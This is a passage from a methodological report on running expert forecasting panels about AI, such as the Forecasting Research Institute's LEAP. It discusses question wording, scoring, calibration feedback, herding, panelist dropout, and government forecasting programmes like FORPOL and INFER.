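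Those answers are convincing for questions on which informed people tend to agree. In the adversarial collaboration, two informed groups understood each other and still gave medians of 20% and 0.12%, so each could have predicted the other's median without believing it. Predicting the median is even easier in a repeated panel like LEAP, which publishes its medians, because a panelist can enter the last one. Scoring catastrophe forecasts this way would keep unusual views out of the record, even though one of the panel's purposes is to record disagreement.

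Organisers can avoid this by asking panelists separately what they believe and what they think the others will say, and scoring only the second answer. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar when they asked superforecasters for their own probability of extinction and for their estimate of the experts' probability. In choice matching, another option, people pick an answer and predict how everyone's answers will be distributed. Their score depends partly on the predictions of those who picked the same answer, so under certain assumptions even people with minority views do best by answering honestly. Murphy and colleagues name both methods as candidates for LEAP. The Institute used neither in the first three waves and was running experiments to choose one.

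### The LEAP scenario question

The Institute had trouble with a question that asked experts to predict one another's views. In Wave 1, it described the slow and rapid scenarios for 2030 that it later reused in Wave 9, along with a moderate scenario in which AI is an effective collaborator. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress so far. It plans to settle the question by surveying the panel in December 2030.

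The first version of the paper, in November 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that panelists had not given those probabilities. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, then showed that the paper had mixed up three quantities:

- the probability that progress will be rapid, which the main text claimed to report
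- the probability that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid, which a footnote described
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", which the Institute had actually asked for

The share of panelists an expert expects to choose an answer can differ greatly from the expert's own probability. An expert might put the chance of rapid progress at 23% and expect 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The Institute scores this kind of answer by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average share, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%. An expert with the same expectations who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. But an expert who misread the question and entered a personal probability of 23% would have given the same answer.

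At least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, misread the question, as he said in a comment on the forum. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the Institute was asking, so titotal thought other panelists had probably misread it too. Nobody can now find out which question each panelist answered, even if the paper is reworded.

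The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in both the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the Institute defended the question's design, saying that the organisers wanted to score forecasts and that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one expert's, and that the paper's main findings had other support. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the paper as a whole, but noted that only a few of the 18 questions, including this one, were about AI progress in general.

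titotal proposed asking each panelist for their own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that the panel will choose it, and perhaps for the share of the panel that would agree if it came true. The Institute could score the last two and publish the first as the experts' opinion. Bouchard had a different complaint, that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, which some forecasters do not expect by 2030. People who expect less than that had no option that fitted, and a high starting point may have made the other scenarios seem more plausible.

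By 2026 the Institute was wording at least some of these questions more clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in Wave 8 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert said 80%. This is the probability of a yes-or-no event, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. An expert who thinks the technology will arrive but that colleagues will keep denying it would give a low number.

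### What unclear questions cost

The Institute discarded all the answers to a Wave 3 question about how much school time students would spend with AI teaching tools, because panelists had read it in opposite ways. At the usual eight minutes a question, the roughly 250 experts who answered that wave spent a total of about 33 hours on the question, and their fees for it came to roughly $6,900.

Mistakes in the background material also waste experts' time, especially for those who check the figures. Panelists answering a question about employment saw a table that gave the 2024 total for blue-collar jobs as 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million, apparently because someone had copied the white-collar figure. The growth rate printed below, 2.67%, was right, but an expert who checked it against the table would have got 11% and had to work out which number to trust.

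Experts may also come to doubt that the organisers will report their answers correctly. If a policy researcher answers a question about a panel vote and the answer is reported as their own 23% chance of superhuman AI, they have a reason to be more guarded next time, or to leave. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. LEAP's largest fall in completed expert surveys came right after the wave with the scenario question, but this is weak evidence because the public criticism came months later and panels often lose the most people early on.

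Organisers can find many problems with wording before a wave opens by asking a few people to answer a draft and explain each question in their own words. They can also add a box to each question labelled "I'm not sure what this question means". If a fifth of the panel ticks it, the organisers can correct the wording while the wave is still open and ask those who have already answered to check their forecasts.

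### Recurring and one-off questions

Murphy and colleagues divide LEAP's questions into recurring ones, which they intend to repeat once a year, and one-off questions about new developments, such as a new model or a policy debate. Recurring questions let organisers measure how experts' views change. One-off questions spare experts from answering the same questions over and over, but they can go out of date quickly, as the METR question in Wave 8 did.

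Twelve waves of five or six questions each would allow 60 to 72 questions a year. If a third of them were recurring, the Institute could follow 20 to 24 topics while asking each expert the same question only once a year. This would give experts fewer chances to copy their old answers than economic surveys that repeat questions every quarter. But three years of surveys would then produce only three readings of each topic, so one confusing question would spoil a third of the series.

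Murphy and colleagues say one advantage of a long-running panel is that they can improve questions before asking them again. But if they reword the scenario question and the answers change, they won't be able to tell whether experts changed their minds or just understood the question better. They could give the old wording to a random half of the panel and the new wording to the other half, then use the difference between the halves to make the old and new forecasts comparable.

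The Institute sometimes uses one wave to prepare questions for the next. In Wave 1, it asked panelists to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. It grouped the replies into seven limitations, such as making up information and lacking long-term memory, and in Wave 2 asked what share of the expert panel would still consider each one serious in 2030. Panelists could see their own ideas in the next survey. The Institute also gave some of its prizes for limitations that others had missed, which rewards originality that scoring against the consensus would discourage.

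### Letting experts skip questions

An economist may know little about biological weapons, and a machine-learning researcher may know nothing about electricity markets. Letting experts skip questions outside their field, as in the Delphi study, saves time and avoids collecting guesses.

Skipping can bias the result when experts' interest in a question is correlated with their opinion. Suppose 40 of 100 experts work on AI safety and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% on average, while the other 60 put it at 2%. The mean for all 100 is 5.2%. If 36 of the safety researchers answer and only 18 of the others do, the mean rises to 7.3%. Weighting by field would bring it back to 5.2% if those who skipped have similar views to those in their field who answered.

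LEAP's waivers for inside information may remove the people who know most about a question. Only 8% of LEAP's experts worked at a top lab. If half of those lab experts waived a question about the next generation of models, their share of the answers would fall to about 4%, and the published median would mainly reflect the views of outsiders.

Public forecasting sites let users choose which questions to answer and adjust the scoring to account for those choices. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, so they gain little by answering only easy questions. This makes the ranking fairer but doesn't control who answers each question, which matters more to a panel that publishes medians.

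McCaslin and colleagues let experts choose between a survey of three questions and one of six, and picked the questions at random, so the experts controlled how much work they did but not the topics. With only 11 experts, each question got four to six answers, which is far too few for a reliable average, but the same design would produce plenty in a panel of 300. Organisers could also ask everyone two or three core questions on risk and let people skip the rest if they give a reason. Organisers would need to respond differently to "Outside my field", "I have inside information" and "I don't understand the question".

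### Taking questions from panelists

LEAP's organisers collect question ideas from research papers, forecasting sites, an academic advisory board and the panelists. Staff write the final versions, as they did for the conditional trees, because interviewers thought drafting detailed resolution rules was a poor use of an expert's time. Turning one expert's idea into a usable question can take several people many hours, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and trying language models for part of the work.

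Experts propose different questions from those popular online. Of the conditional-tree questions, 20% concerned AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and another 20% concerned concrete harms, compared with 12% and 7% on the forecasting sites. Organisers also can't easily guess which questions experts would choose. Five colleagues who knew the worried experts well ranked the questions on their behalf, but their rankings only weakly matched the experts' own. One question that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

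Taking questions from panelists can skew the selection towards the interests of the most enthusiastic members. In the interviews for the conditional trees, 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, so the questions reflect the interests of people who are worried about it. Organisers could invite suggestions from a random sample of members in each field, including sceptics, and publish how many of the final questions came from each group.

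Experts who see their own question in a survey may be more likely to come back, but none of these projects has tested this. Nor has any of them tested whether the choice of topics, the mix of recurring and one-off questions or the right to skip affects how many people stay. The closest evidence is the UK panel study of the general public by Kostadintcheva and colleagues, in which people who had enjoyed earlier surveys less were more likely to miss the next one. LEAP could cheaply test whether using experts' own questions keeps them involved. The Institute could ask a random half of its experts to suggest a question, use some of the suggestions in the following waves, and compare after six months how many surveys each half had completed. With about 150 experts in each half, the test could detect only a fairly large difference, roughly 15 percentage points if 70% of the comparison group were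 still answering.

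## Feedback on accuracy and on other experts' forecasts

After a wave closes, organisers can report four things back to a panelist, who can learn something different from each.

| Feedback | Example | What a panelist can learn | When organisers can send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | "The event happened" | A new fact about the subject, but not whether 20% was a reasonable forecast | When the question settles |
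| A personal score | "Your average Brier score is 0.23" | How accurate the forecasts were overall, but not what to change | After many questions settle |
| A calibration table | "A third of the events you put at 10% happened" | Which probabilities were too high or too low | After a great many questions settle |
| The group's numbers and reasons | "The median was 5%, mainly because..." | Facts and arguments the panelist missed, but not who is right | As soon as the wave closes |

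Organisers can report the group's forecasts and reasons on any question, even one about extinction by 2100, but they can't give the other kinds of feedback in the table until the outcomes are known.

### A calibration table for one expert

Suppose an expert has 20 settled yes-or-no questions and answered 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% each time.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
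|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Luck could easily have produced the results in this table, although they make the expert look overconfident and seem to suggest avoiding extreme probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 20 forecasts would have an 11% chance of seeing two or more of the six 10% events happen, a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the four 90% events fail to happen, and a 42% chance of seeing at least one of these two results.

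The expert's average Brier score is 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. If two of the 20 events had turned out differently, so that only one of the 10% events and all four of the 90% events happened, the average would have been 0.15. That is a good score, and the one a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from these forecasts.

The standard error of the observed share falls slowly as forecasts accumulate. It is about 12 percentage points with six forecasts at 10%, and reducing it to 3 points takes 100. If an expert answered 10% on a fifth of LEAP's questions and every question settled immediately, collecting 100 such forecasts would take seven or eight years. Some questions cover several dates, which produces more forecasts, but the answers for dates such as 2027 and 2030 are closely related.

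Pooling the panel's answers does not solve the problem. When 300 experts have each answered the same 20 settled questions, they have made 6,000 forecasts, but these cover only 20 events. If those events turned out unusually, the whole panel will look badly calibrated.

Forecasts on several AI questions can also be wrong for the same reason. XPT participants forecast AI scores on three tests, MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). AI models did much better than they expected on all three. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the outcomes probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. These would appear as three errors in a calibration table, although forecasters may have made only one, underestimating language models.

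Organisers can use psychological tests as well as past scores to identify good forecasters early. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compares the two as predictors of who will do well in forecasting competitions. Test results were useful while people had short records, and past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated.

### Experiments on scores and calibration

In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people can learn to be well calibrated. Participants attended 11 sessions, gave 200 probabilities in each, and received detailed feedback after each one. They improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The researchers did not measure participants'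 willingness to continue.

One good report may be enough, which is encouraging for expert panels. But that report covered 200 answers the researchers could check immediately. At LEAP's pace, an expert would need about three years, the planned length of the project, to give 200 answers, and many of those questions would still be open then.

In 1992, George Benson and Dilek Önkal compared types of feedback on forecasts of football games. Learning only the results had very little effect on people's forecasts. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, again in one step. This experiment also measured forecasting performance, not retention. It suggests that emailing panelists the outcome of each question will do little for their calibration, although they may still like to know the outcomes.

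*The value of feedback in forecasting competitions* reports more favourable evidence from an online contest, in which feedback significantly improved accuracy. Competitors got instant feedback from a public leaderboard and could use it to revise and resubmit the same forecasts, whereas LEAP panelists will have to apply what they learn to new questions, months or years later.

### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

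The Good Judgment Project tested several ways of improving forecasters in four tournaments between September 2011 and May 2015. Each year it gave volunteers 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned them to get training or not, and to work alone or with others.

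The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, update in proportion to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. In each of the four tournaments, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes training as one of several advantages. Forecasters who worked in teams or prediction markets were about 10% more accurate than those who worked alone. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's lead over rival research programmes. The findings on training and teamwork come from random assignment, but the recruitment figure comes from comparing programmes that also differed in other ways.

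These gains in accuracy don't show whether training or teamwork kept people involved, and uneven dropout could have affected the results. The training analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training had caused weaker forecasters to give up, the trained group would have looked more accurate for that reason alone. The training experiment also can't show how seeing scores affected forecasters, because those with and without training could all see their own score and their rank within their condition.

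Each year the project also gave its best forecasters very positive feedback by naming them superforecasters and putting them in elite teams of 12. Some experts whom the researchers consulted predicted that these people had been lucky and would fall back towards the average, or that the title would go to their heads. Instead, they did as well the next year. But they had received a flattering label and strong teammates at the same time, so it is unclear which helped. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to test how ordinary forecasters would do if researchers told them they had exceptional promise. The label may also be one reason superforecasters stay in panels longer than experts do, but nobody has tested that.

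AI experts would probably benefit more from training than from teamwork. An hour of training is a small addition to the nine hours a year that LEAP takes, and AI experts may know little about forecasting. Teams depend on prompt replies, and getting them was a problem in the XPT.

### Group feedback in Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

Panelists can learn from each other long before any question is resolved, as the experts in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks did between rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. It lists long time frames and expert dropout among the method's traditional limitations, and mentions a newer version in which generative AI helps the group reach consensus.

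Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a modified Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. They break a risk into steps, such as the number of criminal groups that might attempt a cyberattack and their chance of succeeding at each stage, and ask experts to estimate each one:

1. **Investigate:** each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone.
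2. **Discuss:** the experts compare their estimates and explain them, while superforecasters question their reasons.
3. **Estimate:** each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the second estimates.

A typical question is how likely a cybercrime group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has an AI model that can solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. The expert answers with the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the range is meant to reduce overconfidence.

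Discussion is most useful when an expert has misunderstood something. Suppose five experts estimate that probability at 5%, 8%, 10%, 30% and 60%, an average of 22.6%. In the discussion, the person who said 60% realises that the question was about one kind of malware, not any kind, and changes the estimate to 15%. The average falls to 13.6%, so the misreading had raised the group's estimate by two-thirds.

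The protocol takes far more of an expert's time than a LEAP survey. For a model with 20 quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, an expert gives 400 numbers per round, 800 in total. Murray and colleagues let experts complete the two rounds in their own time to prevent fatigue, and don't ask how AI would change probabilities that are already above 85%. One model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time work. That may be reasonable for a small group of specialists on a single project, but not for 339 people every month.

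### Herding and lost independence

Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If experts see each other's numbers and move towards them, they start to share mistakes. This is called herding. When the errors of any two experts have the same correlation ρ, an average of n experts is only as precise as an average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

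With 300 experts, the effective number of independent experts is 75 if their errors have a correlation of 0.01, and about 10 if the correlation is 0.1. A small increase in shared error can remove most of the benefit of a large panel.

Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues showed this effect in 2011 by asking 144 people the same factual questions five times. Between rounds, some people saw others' answers, some saw the average answer, and some saw neither. Answers moved closer together among those who saw either, but the groups' collective estimates did not become more accurate. Anyone reading the final answers might have taken the closer agreement as a sign that people knew more.

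Herding is less of a problem when people have firm views. In the XPT and the 2023 adversarial collaboration, experts and sceptics read each other's arguments for weeks or months and hardly changed their forecasts. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is a single case, and the expert's job was to look for errors, but it suggests that specialists don't accept every number that organisers show them. Panelists are probably more likely to follow the group on subjects outside their field, where they have little knowledge of their own to weigh against the median.

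Private first estimates limit the damage from herding in two ways. Experts have to form an opinion before they see anyone else's, and organisers keep a record of what the group thought independently. Organisers can publish both rounds and, once the outcomes are known, check whether the second was more accurate. If the spread of answers halves between rounds and few people give a new reason, herding is a likely explanation. When the second estimate is also private, nobody has to disagree with a senior colleague or back down in public.

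LEAP has no discussion stage, partly because of the XPT's results. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that LEAP's panelists are still not fully independent, since they all receive the same background information and past data. When a question is repeated, the medians published after the earlier wave are another shared influence.

The Institute could get some of the benefits of group feedback without a long discussion. After an expert submits a forecast, the survey could show the current median and the two most common arguments on each side, and invite the expert to revise the forecast. The Institute would store both forecasts and publish the first as the independent one. An expert who had entered 60% and saw a median of 5% might notice that they had misread the question, which could have saved some of the answers to the discarded question about AI in schools. The extra step might add a few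 minutes to each survey, and panelists who answer first would have to wait until there were enough forecasts to show.

### Whether low scores drive people away

An expert with a public reputation has more to lose from a bad score than a hobbyist. For a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions on political and economic events from 284 experts, and had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to cooperate. LEAP's experts may be just as wary of being scored.

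Research on workplaces suggests that rankings can discourage people. In a three-year trial, the economist Iwan Barankay found that furniture salespeople sold about 11% more when they stopped receiving feedback on their rank. In another experiment, he found that online workers who learned their rank were less likely to return for more work. The second result is more relevant to panel organisers, who want experts to keep participating. But neither group resembles AI experts, whose income doesn't depend on forecasting and who may be curious about how well they did. No published experiment has tested how scores affect dropout in an expert panel.

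Comparing experts with the panel's median every year would discourage many of them, because the median of a large group usually beats most of its members. Rankings can distort forecasts even when there is no prize. As Witkowski et al. explain, Lichtendahl and Winkler's model of this distortion also covers forecasters who simply value being the best.

If low scorers do leave, the panel can appear to have improved when its members haven't. Suppose 100 experts average a Brier score of 0.15 and another 100 average 0.25, so the panel averages 0.20. After receiving their scores, 40 of the less accurate experts quit. The average improves to 0.19 although nobody forecasts any better, and the panel's medians no longer include the views of the 40 who left. This may not matter to an organiser who wants accuracy, but it is a problem for one who wants to know what the field thinks.

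Organisers can reduce the risk by sending scores privately and letting people choose whether to appear in a ranking. The platform where academics forecast the results of social science studies hides names on its leaderboards by default. It ranks people by average error only after they have made at least ten numeric forecasts with known results, from at least five studies. Organisers can also compare each person's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming nothing will change. A thoughtful forecaster has a fair chance of beating such a rule.

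LEAP could test the effect of scores directly. Murphy and colleagues plan to show forecasters their past performance and measure whether they do better on new questions. If the Institute sends scores to a random half of the experts first, it can also compare how many surveys each half completes in the following six months. It already records completed surveys, so this comparison would take almost no extra work.

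### Waiting for AI questions to settle

The Forecasting Research Institute announced its plan for feedback in November 2025, when the first LEAP questions were about to settle. It has not published any results from the plan or reported that panelists have received their scores. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute's account of a later wave, still describes identifying the most accurate panelists as a future task. Murphy and colleagues expect much more precise evaluations as questions settle in 2027 and 2030.

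Some AI forecasts can be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
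| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A forecaster who held the median view would learn more from this table than from a single score. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for mathematics and machine learning research, too high for software, and much too low for cybersecurity and computer use. Someone who forecasts AI-enabled cybercrime would have good reason to reconsider how fast the underlying skills are improving.

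Organisers can also send experts relevant news before a question settles. In the wave on AI research, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the problems change and later scores could be lower, so this was not a final result. Experts could still have learned from it within weeks instead of waiting until 2030.

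Experts may learn little about the quality of their catastrophe forecasts from feedback on their benchmark forecasts. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with their views on long-run risk, and the next XPT questions do not settle until 2030. On present evidence, an expert who learns in 2027 that their benchmark forecasts were excellent will therefore have little reason to trust their own estimate of extinction risk over a colleague's.

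Experts can get feedback on their method before outcomes are known. Members of the Good Judgment team tested this kind of feedback in a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. They randomly assigned people to be accountable for their accuracy, for how they made their forecasts, for both or for neither. People accountable for their methods received monthly reports comparing them with others, based on judges' opinions and on behaviour that had predicted accuracy in the past. They forecast better than people accountable for neither, but worse than those accountable for accuracy, and the gap grew over time. Feedback on method is therefore a useful substitute while a panel waits for outcomes, but organisers should send accuracy scores once they have them.

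LEAP could give this kind of feedback by telling experts privately which of their rationales the judges scored well and what the others lacked, though keeping the criteria secret limits how specific the feedback can be. A panel could also give new members practice questions with known answers, as Murray and colleagues do with simple calibration exercises before their experts begin estimating. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found only limited carry-over between tasks, so the practice questions should resemble the real ones, for example by asking about past AI benchmark results that experts are unlikely to remember.

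Organisers can also check whether an expert's answers fit together. If someone gives a 1% chance of catastrophe under slow progress, 3% under moderate and 10% under rapid, and these scenarios cover every possibility, their overall forecast has to lie between 1% and 10%. An expert who entered 15% has made a mistake somewhere, and the survey can point this out on the same page. Passing the check doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, since someone who consistently overestimates the risk tenfold will pass too.

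## Showing experts how their forecasts were used

An expert who has answered many surveys may wonder whether anyone uses the answers. Organisers can send experts the results, credit them publicly, or tell them that someone considered the forecasts when making a decision. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, LEAP panelists can read the medians from every wave without learning whether any official has read them.

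Nobody appears to have tested whether giving AI experts results, credit or news of a decision keeps them in a panel. The evidence comes from experiments on general survey panels and from government forecasting programmes, which didn't run experiments on this question.

### Sending back the results

Survey researchers have studied for some time whether sharing results with respondents affects participation. *Informing Panel Members about Study Results* (Scherpenzeel and Toepoel, 2014) compared traditional and innovative forms of feedback. Other experiments have tested information and appeals as incentives, with mixed results. In *What's the Benefit of a Video?*, Kalleitner, Mühlböck and Kittel offered people invited to a web survey a video with information tailored to their life situation. The offer did not increase participation, and the researchers concluded that such videos are useful only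 under specific conditions.

In *Improving Survey Response Rates in Online Panels*, Pedersen and Nielsen randomly varied the incentives and messages they sent to 6,162 panel members. An appeal to members' self-interest and a lottery each raised the response rate. Offering to donate to a good cause lowered it, which supports keeping donations optional for experts.

AI experts probably value a panel's results more than the public values a video, because the results show what their peers think about their own field. But experts can read LEAP's published medians without answering any questions, so publishing them gives experts no reason to stay on the panel. For results to be an incentive, organisers would have to give panelists something outsiders don't get, such as the numbers a few days early or a page comparing their answers with those of others in their field.

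### Giving credit

In the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks, panelists could become co-authors. Saeri and colleagues list 188 authors, five of whom formed the core research team. Many of the others had answered as experts. The contribution statement credits everyone outside the core team with investigation and with reviewing and editing the paper. The researchers thank about 50 more experts by name, and the remaining experts chose to stay anonymous. The researchers removed names from the answers and published only aggregates, so readers can't see what any individual answered.

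Authorship may have helped keep experts in the study, but the researchers did not test its effect. Authorship also suits some experts better than others. A young academic gains a publication, while a lab employee may need permission to put their name on a paper about the dangers of their employer's products. An expert who thinks the panel overestimates the risks may not want to be an author of its conclusions.

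A monthly panel could offer authorship of an annual paper to everyone who completes, say, nine of the twelve surveys. Like a completion bonus, the offer would stop motivating anyone who had missed four. Organisers could partly offset this by thanking everyone else by name, with their consent.

LEAP rewards good reasoning with prizes for rationales, and a Czech project offers some evidence on how such prizes affect participation. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* describes a tournament that Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank, ran for public institutions. Every three weeks, the organisers awarded prizes for the most informative rationales. In a preliminary account, they judged these prizes the most effective explicit reward for keeping most forecasters engaged. In the final account, they reported that the prizes had raised the basic quality of contributions but that forecasters did not visibly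 compete to write outstanding ones. These are the organisers' impressions, because everyone was eligible for the prizes and there was no comparison group.

Organisers can also publicise only the successes. RAND, a US policy research organisation, ran a public forecasting site and interviewed two of its forecasters by name for *Forecasting Best Practices*. One had the best accuracy score from May to September, and the other had written September's best rationale. When the site closed, RAND kept its accuracy rankings online as a permanent record, under the forecasters' chosen usernames. An expert with a public reputation might accept this kind of credit more readily than a full ranking under real names.

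### Forecasting for governments

FORPOL ran from October 2022 to March 2023 and asked 54 questions, most of them developed with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments. Each partner chose a topic, attended a workshop to turn it into questions, and later received a report with the forecasts and the reasons for them. For example, the Czech Ministry of Education asked about the demand for teachers, and the Ministry of Justice asked about forensic experts.

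The number of people forecasting each week fell from about 160 to about 40, a loss of roughly 21% a month. This happened even though the tournament had ministries as readers, though losses might have been heavier without them. Czech Priorities blamed the tournament's length, the complexity of many questions, and long-term questions whose outcomes would be known too late for forecasters to be rewarded.

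One of the project's organisers told a reader that forecasters definitely cared who would use their predictions and to what effect. But turnout and accuracy varied little between questions, apart from a few badly designed ones. After exit interviews with the top forecasters, the organiser suggested that forecasters need to believe they are not "shouting into the void", but that once they do, a more consequential question adds little.

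That account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The interviews covered people who had done well, and those who left may have felt differently. Almost every question also had an institution that would read the forecasts, so the organisers could hardly compare these questions with ones that had no reader.

A handful of the partners acted on the forecasts. One case concerned the redesign of debt relief in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. The Slovak finance ministry had asked for probabilities of extreme economic scenarios to check its own judgement. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their policymaking, but the organisers saw no evidence of it. Partners who had chosen a topic because it would be generally useful usually didn't act on the forecasts. Czech Priorities estimated that only about a quarter of promising contacts see the process through.

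In the think tank's most striking example, forecasters estimated soon after the Russian invasion of Ukraine how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic. Staff turned the answers into scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 people, while widely circulated estimates were in the tens of thousands. More than 430,000 had arrived by the end of 2022. Several ministries used the resulting study, written with a research company, to plan support for housing, schooling and jobs. Officials had an urgent decision to make, and they received the forecast as part of a larger analysis.

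#### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government created the forecasting site Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government office, runs the site, and the forecasters are mostly officials. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. Only around 200 of them forecast regularly in a given month.

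Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to INFER (2023), a US programme that was putting the same questions to its own forecasters. That figure does not show whether people stayed, because a cumulative total can grow while most forecasters are inactive. INFER's announcement describes the site's purpose but gives no example of a decision that used its forecasts.

Officials also need their managers' permission to spend time forecasting. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new US programme, says one lesson of earlier intelligence tournaments was that leaders' support was hard to win, and that without it busy analysts had little incentive to take part. A lab researcher on an AI panel could face the same obstacle, even if the government is very interested in the answers.

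#### From Foretell to INFER to RAND

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University launched Foretell, a public forecasting site on technology and security. CSET used the forecasts to judge which of three scenarios for the next five years the world was heading towards. Pineda (2020) reported in *The Making of a Top Forecaster* that more than 500 people had accuracy scores by November 2020.

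In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told Foretell's more than 2,000 forecasters that US government policymakers would now define the questions. Russell also promised that the forecasts would directly support policy guidance and spending decisions, and that the organisers would hold events on how the forecasts were being used.

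The figures below come from the organisers' reviews of each year. The 2023 total is calculated from the reported 30% increase.

| Year | Forecasts | Pro Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 33,000 | 86 |
| 2023 | About 43,000 | 85 |
| 2024 | 32,565 | 50 |

The organisers selected Pro Forecasters for their record and paid them. In 2022 this group made nearly 20,000 forecasts, about 60% of the total, although they were fewer than a tenth of the 900 or so active forecasters. In 2023 the average forecaster made 36% more forecasts than the year before, according to INFER's *Looking back* (2023). The total rose by only 30%, so the number of forecasters must have fallen by about 4%. The growth therefore came from forecasters making more forecasts on average, and much of it could have come from the paid group.

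In 2024 the total fell by about a quarter. RAND took over the site that February and relaunched it in September, and the number of Pro Forecasters fell to 50. The site had government readers in all three years, so their presence can't explain why participation rose and then fell. The changes in management and in the size of the paid group are more likely causes.

The readers included parts of the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. They received quarterly reports, and alerts when a forecast moved sharply. In INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022), the organisers wrote that these readers valued the context around the forecasts at least as much as the numbers. Neither that review nor the next one identifies a decision that changed because of the forecasts.

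RAND (2024) was more specific about use, though most of the uses it described were still planned. Researchers studying whether China could build advanced chip-making machines were comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts, and expected the results to inform policy proposals. Others planned to cite forecasts on African security in later commentaries. Forecasters could therefore learn who was reading their work, but seldom what difference it had made. The programme has since ended, after seven seasons and 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

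### How the Survey of Professional Forecasters recovered

More than 50 people answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters each quarter in its first years, but by 1988 fewer than 20 did, according to *Introducing* (Croushore, 1993). The survey's sponsors, the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, stopped it after the first quarter of 1990. The Philadelphia Fed restarted it later that year, and participation rose into the 30s.

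Croushore and Stark, who have both run the revived survey, write in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2019) that the survey's sponsors had lost interest and that Victor Zarnowitz, the economist who had promoted it from the start, had retired. Croushore, then at the Philadelphia Fed, had just used the data in a research project and offered to take the survey over.

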